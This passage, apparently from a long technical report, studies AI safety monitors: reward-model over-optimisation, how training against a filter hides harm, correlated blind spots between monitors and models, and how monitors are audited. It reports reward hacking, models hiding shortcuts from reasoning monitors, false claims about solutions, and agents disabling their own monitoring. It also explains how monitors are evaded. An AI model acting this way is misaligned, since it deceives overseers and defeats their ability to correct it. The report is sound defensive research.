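- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. Four times the best amount of selection, measured in nats, therefore wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

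The decline requires the relation between score and quality to change at high scores. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may score length highly. Strong selection will then favor answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length may no longer improve quality. Random errors in the score don't explain the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. Stronger selection then still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score.

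Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The exact values are out of date because the experiments used GPT-3 models. The experiments also treated the large model as always right, so they didn't account for mistakes in human judgement.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much selection a given amount of data can support. For *M* comparisons and *K* nats, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

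√min(ln *M*, *K*).

Once *K* passes about ln *M*, the comparisons provide no more information, and further selection risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter model acted as the judge and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

For a threshold filter, *K* is ln(1/*p*), so the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/*p*. A filter that passes one answer in 1,000 would need about 100 times as many comparisons as one that passes one in ten. That is practical if a model makes the comparisons, but much less so if experts do. The result concerns average quality, whereas a safety monitor has to catch rare, very bad answers. The theory also assumes that quality follows a normal distribution, which may describe those answers poorly.

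### Safety scores on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to test reward models on new questions, most of them from real users. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows four of the results, in percent. Gemini and Claude are general language models used as judges.

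| Model | Safety | Average over six areas |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5 | 76.5 |

A reward model with 8 billion parameters did better on safety than much larger general models of the time. But this is weak evidence that it would work as a safety filter. Each of the 450 safety questions has one answer that declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would get a perfect score. The test also compares answers to the same prompt, while a filter's threshold has to work across prompts.

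A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how useful it is for best-of-*n* sampling. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 answers. The tasks used to measure performance covered areas such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, but not safety.

The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model. Those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some of the top scorers gave poor results because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. A reward model that is good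 at choosing between a fixed model's answers can therefore be a poor guide when a model is trained to maximize its scores.

### What training does to a filter

Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter detects 900 of the harmful ones with no false alarms. If the model has never trained on the filter's score, 100 of the 9,100 delivered answers are harmful.

Now suppose the developer trains the model to avoid the filter's penalty, and the harmful answers that the filter detects fall by 95%, from 900 to 45. Training has no direct effect on the other 100, because the filter never penalised them. In a worse case, the model also learns to produce some of the same harm in forms that the filter misses. The last row assumes that this happens to 450 of the 900 answers and that another 405 become harmless.

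| | Harmful answers detected | Harmful answers missed | Miss rate | Harmful share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the score | 900 | 100 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Detected harm becomes rare | 45 | 100 | 69% | 1.0% |
| Half the detected harm changes form | 45 | 550 | 92% | 5.5% |

Alerts fall by 95% in both trained cases, so a developer can't distinguish the two cases by counting alerts. But the harm that reaches users is almost unchanged in one case and five times as common in the other. The filter's miss rate rises sharply in both cases even though the filter is the same, so a miss rate measured before training is no longer valid.

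Training on the score still has an advantage. In the middle row, the trained model itself produces 145 harmful answers instead of 1,000, so it does far less damage if the filter fails or someone forgets to switch it on, as happened with Anthropic's contractor chats.

A filter can also become part of training without anyone planning to train against it. Beirami and colleagues mention that Llama 2's developers used best-of-*n* answers for further training. If a developer trains the next model only on answers that pass a safety filter, that model also learns from the unsafe answers the filter missed.

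### The Gemini 4 Argon finding

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes an accidental case of this kind of training. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, earns a good grade without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

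*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related words appeared. Over the same training run, features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have made the problem appear to have shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

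This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger runs. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the finding as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

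OpenAI had studied the same problem in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by reading a stronger model's written reasoning, and that adding such a monitor to the training reward helped when optimisation was light. Under heavier optimisation, the models learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking.

Penalising only the final answer may still affect the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a test in which a model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector. The researchers penalised the word "detector" only in the final answer, to see whether the model would also use it less in its reasoning. The title indicates that this can happen.

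Results for a recent commercial model fit the same pattern but don't establish its cause. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt it into cheating. It almost never cheated in most environments, and cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. But it made false claims about its solutions and exploited weak graders about as much as an earlier model. On one task, a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it gives no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

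### Held-out filters, ensembles and retraining

One remedy is to train with one filter and monitor with another. The second, held-out filter can show whether harm has disappeared or only changed form, if it detects some of what the first one misses. In the example above, a held-out filter that caught half of the missed answers would flag about 50 of them in the middle row and 275 in the last.

A held-out filter stays independent only if nobody uses it to steer training. If a developer trains eight versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts from the filter, this best-of-8 selection applies at most 1.2 nats of selection pressure. That is mild compared with reinforcement learning, but the pressure grows if the developer also revises the training data after each alert.

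Another remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the system uses the lowest score, so an answer must satisfy all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and other pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful answers independently, together they miss 0.1%. If they all make the same mistakes, they still miss 10%. Reward models built from the same base model may well be closer to the second case.

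Developers can also retrain the reward model on the changed model's answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score rises by β*d* ln *k*. Four rounds add 1.39β*d*, and 16 rounds add twice that. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

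Retraining works only if the new judgements catch what the old reward model missed. A person who compares two answers that both hide a shortcut may choose the more convincing one, and the next reward model will learn to score it highly. The judges therefore need more information than the filter had, such as the results of running the code, and somebody has to supply it in every round.

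## Whether monitors share blind spots with the systems they watch

A monitor is useful only when the AI system gets something wrong, because flagging a request that a chatbot already refuses prevents no harm. A monitor's average miss rate can therefore be misleading, since the monitor may do worst on the requests that also fool the chatbot.

### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases and their mistakes are independent, both miss 1%. Otherwise the joint miss rate depends on the correlation *r* between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checks always miss the same cases. For miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, the joint rate is

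*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *r* √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)).

When both rates are 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

| Correlation | Cases that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests can act as a first check, and a monitor as a second. If the two checks' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the monitor misses 10% of all harmful requests but 55% of those the chatbot answers.

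Correlation matters even more when both checks are very reliable. Two independent checks that each miss one case in 1,000 jointly miss one in a million. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to about 11 in a million. Testing can't easily rule out such a small correlation, because showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million harmful cases with no joint misses. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

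Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that even exact correlations between pairs of checks don't determine how often three or more checks will all miss the same case. For example, three checks could each miss 10% of cases, with no correlation between any two of them, and all miss the same 1%. If they were fully independent, they would all miss only 0.1%. In Chen's tests, all 67 language models failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, but its margin of error (3.0% to 8.1%) lies entirely above the prediction.

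### Programs written separately from one specification

Engineers faced the problem of shared blind spots long before language models. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least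 two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only 127 inputs.

Students who had never worked together made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one program checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They concluded only that calculations assuming independence can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method never works. Some advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms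 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. Five agent systems, running 23 models, wrote 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, using three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

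Using a different vendor's agent reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, so much of this gain comes from outvoting it. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs. An organisation that has three coding agents each write a monitor from the same policy should similarly expect voting to remove mistakes made by only one monitor, but not those shared by two or more.

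### How a monitor and an agent come to fail together

A monitor can share a failure with the system it watches for four reasons:

- Both run on the same base model, or the monitor reads the watched model's internal activations.
- They are different models that learned the same habits from similar training data.
- Both follow the same mistaken specification.
- Both rely on the same false or incomplete evidence.

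The kinds of monitor described so far differ in their exposure.

| Kind of monitor | What it may share with the agent | Example of a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shield computed from a world model | Specification, evidence | A faulty sensor misleads both |
| Temporal rule with a language-model labeler | Base model, training data, specification, evidence | Both mistake a promise to pay for a payment |
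| Access policy with a proof | Specification, evidence | The approved target grants access to the wrong people, and the agent uses it |
| Trained text classifier | Training data, specification, evidence | Both overlook the harm in an unusual request |
| Probe on the agent's activations | Base model, training data, evidence | The agent misreads a request, so its activations contain little sign of harm |
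| Reward model | Base model, training data, evidence | Both favour a confident answer that hides a shortcut |

A shield or an access policy has no learned parts when it runs, so it can't pick up an agent's tendencies directly. But if a language model wrote the shield's formula or the policy, any misreading of the source document becomes part of the specification, and an agent built on a similar model may well misread the document in the same way. Training an agent against its monitor can also create a shared failure, as the previous section described.

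### Similar mistakes in different models

Whether two language models make similar mistakes is harder to measure than it seems, because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

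κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 90% accuracy and four options per question, it is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.813. If the models agree 90% of the time, κ is (0.9 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance.

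Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. This was partly because the similar models tended to be more accurate, but with accuracy held fixed, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. A monitor that judged this way would be more lenient towards agents similar to itself.

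Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the study paired only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The study used multiple-choice tests and shows only a correlation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where it would give 13%. Being from the same company raised the rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points, and more accurate models had more similar errors regardless of which company made them.

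Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated stronger models. A monitor less capable than the agent it watches could therefore miss mistakes they share and raise false alarms about correct work.

### Monitors that miss what the model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tests for shared blind spots directly on safety monitors, rather than indirectly through exam questions. Karne sent 647 harmful requests to Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, eight times each, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors scored the same requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Four were separate models that read the text, and three read Gemma's activations. Karne tried several wordings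 of each request, and the results given here are for the wording Gemma answered most often, in 340 of the 647 cases.

| Monitor | What it reads | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
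| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused anyway than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The text monitors aren't built on Gemma, so a shared base model can't explain their overlap with it. Karne attributes the overlap to Gemma and the monitors all relying on plainly stated harm to identify harmful requests. The activation monitors caught refused requests about three times as often as answered ones, a wider gap than for any text monitor except Llama Guard 3. This is consistent with the idea that reading Gemma's own activations adds to the shared blind spots.

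Combining monitors hardly helped. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. On 344 requests that Gemma refused or answered depending on the wording, the best single monitor let 153 through. Pairs that flagged a request when either monitor did were no better at the same overall false alarm rate, and all seven monitors together let 184 through. Adding monitors creates more chances for a false alarm, so to keep the overall rate the same, each one needs a stricter threshold and catches less on its own.

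Retraining worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on varied wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. This raised its detection of answered requests from 24% to 89% on held-out cases, although some extra false alarms remained. The blind spot therefore came from the training examples, not from a fixed limit of the classifier.

Developers hope that activation monitors can detect harm that the model represents internally but fails to act on. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this on 15 open models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They compared each monitor with the model's own refusals, after setting the monitor to flag harmless prompts at the same rate as the model refused them.

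| Check | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate model | 40% |

The 44% is less of a success than it looks, because by then the model has largely decided whether to refuse. To find out what the monitor was tracking, Mishra and colleagues examined prompts that one model refused and another answered. A monitor that judged only the prompt would give similar scores whichever model it was attached to, but just before the reply, each model's monitor tended to follow that model's own decision. Among 38 variants, every activation monitor that clearly beat the refusals did the same. Such a monitor can flag requests that the model hesitates over, but not those it is fully willing to answer.

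Some of the improvement also came from how refusals were counted. A program identified them by looking for set phrases, and in a sample of 135 harmful prompts that it recorded as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Llama Guard 3, though independent of the models it was checking, did no better on the prompts recorded as answered, catching 19% of them, compared with 15% to 20% for the monitors that read activations just before the reply.

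These results don't directly apply to the probe in Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which keeps reading activations while the model writes its answer, but the same test would be worth running on it.

### What another model family adds

Using a monitor from a different developer is the easiest way to reduce shared blind spots, but the gain is usually modest. In Chen's tests on a mix of benchmarks, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families.

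A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent checks. If *n* checks have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. However many checks an organisation adds, the total can't exceed 1/*r*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%.

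A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

The strongest models may be the least independent of one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. The models' errors correlated at 0.56 on a general test and 0.60 on safety comparisons. On the general test, the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Errors in the answer key may account for part of this, because when a label is wrong, three judges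 that answer correctly are all marked wrong. With judges that are right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels could make a noticeable difference.

Hossain and colleagues found more independence between strong and weak models. The errors of leading models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On the safety comparisons, this mixed panel's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading judges from different companies. On the general test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time and the three leading judges 93.3%. With only 300 to 400 comparisons in each test, either difference could be due to chance. Weak judges make different mistakes partly because they make many more of them, so their votes should count for less.

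### Different checkers and different evidence

A rule engine or verifier differs from a language model far more than another language model does. It compares values instead of interpreting prose, so a persuasive message can't change its verdict, and it has no learned habits in common with the model. But it also enforces wrong rules, as in the AutoCedar cases where the approved target was wrong.

A second, separately written specification could catch some of these mistakes. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers independently wrote two formal specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote a program. The same approach could work for access policies. Two reviewers would each approve a target for the same document, and a solver would search for a request that one target allows and the other forbids. This would roughly double the reviewing work,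 which already takes the most effort, and it would still miss any misreading that both reviewers shared. A person and a language model would probably share fewer misreadings than two models would.

Changing the evidence can help even when the rule and the checker stay the same. For example, taking the label "paid" from payment records instead of the chat keeps a customer's false claim from misleading both the agent and the labeler. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) likewise recommends that systems requiring several approvals count independent sources of evidence instead of votes.

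Withholding evidence can serve the same purpose. The Claude Code classifier, for example, never receives the agent's explanations, though it still needs the user's messages and the agent's commands.

Independent records exist for payments, permissions and deliveries, but not for whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. That depends on the answer itself, so every monitor has to judge the same text. For rules without such records, the most promising remedy is probably to test and retrain monitors on the requests that the guarded model actually answers, as Karne did.

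Even very different monitors can fail together if the agent can interfere with all of them. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had weakened safety monitoring they could access, after taking routine instructions as permission to do so.

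## How automatically built monitors are audited

A monitor raises no alarm when it misses something, so auditors have to look for its blind spots. They can examine the specification, the monitor built from it, the monitor's results on test cases, and its record in use. A fault in one of these often doesn't show up in the others.

### Checking the specification

Software can find some faults in a specification without information about what the organisation wants. A solver can search for a session that satisfies all the rules, and if none exists, the rules contradict each other. A stricter check tests whether the monitored system can comply whatever its environment does. The mine pump's two rules would pass the first check, because a session without methane satisfies both, but they fail the second if high water and methane can occur together.

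Empty rules are harder to notice. Suppose a rule requires a manager's approval for refunds above 500 euros. Its author wrote the limit in cents, as 50,000, but the payment tool reports amounts in euros, so the rule applies only to refunds above 50,000 euros. The monitor finds no violations in the logs, and compliance looks perfect. A check for impossible conditions won't catch the mistake, because a refund of 60,000 euros is possible. Auditors can have the solver produce a session that breaks the rule and show it to the author, who would probably notice the amount. They can also run the rule over old logs and count how often it applied.

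A specification can pass all these checks and still be wrong, like the hospital rules that blocked every routine order. Finding such errors requires an independent reference. Comparing against formal references exposed 19 wrong targets in AutoCedar's 200-case test, but organisations rarely have such references. A practical substitute is a list of past requests that experts have decided individually. Deciding whether one nurse may open one record is easier than checking a formula, though the list covers only the situations somebody included. The experts should decide before they see the monitor's verdicts, because otherwise they may just agree with them.

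### Reading a shield

Reviewers can read program code or Cedar rules, but a computed shield is usually a lookup table that lists the allowed actions for each state without the reasons for them.

Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain such tables with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The explanation has three levels:

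1. The first tree sorts all states into four categories. In a safe state, every action's risk is within the chosen threshold. In a critical state, this is true of only some actions, and in a dangerous state of none. In an unsafe state, the agent has already broken the rule.
2. A second tree covers one group of critical or dangerous states and explains which actions the shield allows there.
3. An execution tree explains why the shield blocks a particular action. It shows the likeliest ways in which the action could lead to a violation even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The program adds such sequences until their combined probability exceeds the threshold.

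In one example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that braking is the only action allowed, because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will be 2 metres away at the next step, too close to avoid a collision even by braking.

Rieder and colleagues compared the sizes of the shields and trees for a simulated motorway and a taxiing aircraft:

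| Test | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

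The first-level tree classifies every state correctly, so its small size doesn't come from approximation. The second-level trees are small on average, but some are large. With two lanes and variable speed, one has 81 nodes.

The three levels are also better for explaining one decision than for auditing a whole shield. A first-level tree with 57 nodes has 29 end points. If 12 or more of these need a second-level tree of average size, the trees together have more nodes than the single tree with 555.

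Keeping the trees small also depends on people choosing useful quantities for the questions, such as the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. In the largest test, adding one more quantity for a few special cases would have made the tree much smaller, but finding that quantity takes detailed knowledge of the problem.

Rieder and colleagues measure how easy an explanation is to understand by the number of nodes in its tree, and leave a user study to future work. Their results are good evidence that the trees are small, but don't show that an auditor could use them to find a fault in a shield. A direct test would be to plant faults in several shields, give the trees to only half the reviewers, and compare how many faults each group finds.

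The trees also come from the same world model as the shield, so they contain the same errors. In the largest motorway test, the shielded agent crashed a few times during training because the model was not fully accurate. An execution tree can't include a crash that the model rules out. But an engineer who reads in a tree that the car must brake at distances below 5 metres may realise that this is too late on a wet road. That problem would be nearly impossible to notice in a table of 232,216 entries.

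### What a clean test proves

For trained classifiers, most of the evidence has to come from tests. Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is *m*, and auditors try it on *n* harmful cases, drawn independently from the cases it will meet in use. The probability that it misses none of them is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

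(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A clean test on 300 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, and more if the monitor misses any:

| Misses found | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Auditors should plan for the lower rows of the table, because even a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of having no misses in 3,000 cases.

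The cases must also be independent. If a language model makes 3,000 test cases by rewording 30 attacks 100 times each, and the monitor always catches either all versions of an attack or none, the test effectively has 30 cases. Finding no misses then shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%. The bound also stops being valid if developers fix the monitor after each miss and run the same test again, because the monitor now fits those cases. Each new version needs test cases that weren't used to build it.

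Attackers break the assumptions more thoroughly because they look for cases the monitor misses instead of drawing cases at random. If a monitor misses 0.1% of rewordings, an attacker who tries 3,000 independent ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need far fewer attempts.

The mix of attacks can change after an audit, even if no one is deliberately exploiting the monitor's weaknesses. Suppose a monitor catches every attack except those hidden in one image format, which accounts for 0.05% of attacks when the auditors collect their cases. They could correctly certify a miss rate below 0.1%. If the format later becomes popular and accounts for 5% of attacks, the miss rate rises to 5%, though the monitor hasn't changed.

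Auditors can also check the tests themselves by damaging the monitor on purpose. If they delete a rule and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that rule. This works well for written rules, but a trained classifier has no separate rules to delete.

### Label errors in guardrail benchmarks

A test result also depends on the labels that mark each case as harmful or harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a trained safety classifier, describes a review of 1,420 cases in which the classifier disagreed with an English-language benchmark. The reviewers decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), that the classifier was wrong in 648, and that the other 41 were controversial.

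Wrong labels accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms, because the benchmark often labelled harmless text, such as paraphrasing exercises and obvious exaggeration, as harmful. These errors make a monitor that blocks too much score better than it should.

However, the developers judged their own product's failures and did not re-examine its successes. When the classifier and the benchmark made the same mistake, the case counted as a success, so nobody rechecked it. Correcting only the failures can only raise the score, so "conservative lower bound" is too generous a description of the paper's corrected figures.

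Label errors also make very low miss rates hard to demonstrate. If 1% of the cases labelled harmful are really harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 30 out of 3,000. People then have to decide whether each apparent miss is the monitor's error or the label's, and a lenient reviewer can make a failing monitor pass by blaming the labels for real misses.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a larger attempt to repair the labels. Its benchmark, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 samples from nine datasets under 15 categories of harm. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled the remaining cases. This should remove many careless mistakes, but not mistakes that the models share.

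About half of GuardZoo's samples are unsafe, or roughly 1,080 per category. Even a perfect score in a typical category would therefore show only that the monitor's miss rate is below about 0.3%. Only about 8% of the samples come from the three datasets that test judgements about agents' actions, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a monitor works well on agents.

Audits of labels can be small too. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a request's safety depends on the situation in an accompanying image, and includes a human check of 20 items. Even if such a check finds no errors, up to 14% of the benchmark's labels could be wrong. According to the paper, random label swaps would shrink the effect it measures, while errors related to the models' scores could exaggerate it.

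### How companies test monitors in use

A monitor in use is one part of a longer process, and a harmful action can be missed at any stage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined how AI companies evaluate their monitoring of agents that work inside the company. In this kind of monitoring, a model flags suspicious transcripts after the agents have acted, and people review them.

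OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might cause. GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about such monitoring, and concluded that these two had not published enough for outsiders to judge how well their monitoring works.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' sessions, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks in those sessions, later filters keep 80% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they receive. The company then catches only 58% of all attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9).

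OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this gives little information if employees notice only the obvious cases. Even for the kind of incident employees notice, if there were 30 reports, flagging all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 10%. According to IT Brief UK, no real conversation triggered the monitor's highest severity level in five months. This could mean that the agents never schemed or that the monitor can't recognise scheming.

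GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of agents' outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, the share of those the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. That may be the hardest recommendation to follow, because companies have few real attacks by misaligned agents to compare the synthetic ones with.

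### What outside evaluators can examine

Outsiders have measured part of what GovAI asks for. For three weeks in the summer of 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two testers, Rein and Kaufman, had access to the company's code and the monitor's prompts, and interviewed about a dozen staff (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Their 61-page report went to OpenAI, and only a short summary is public.

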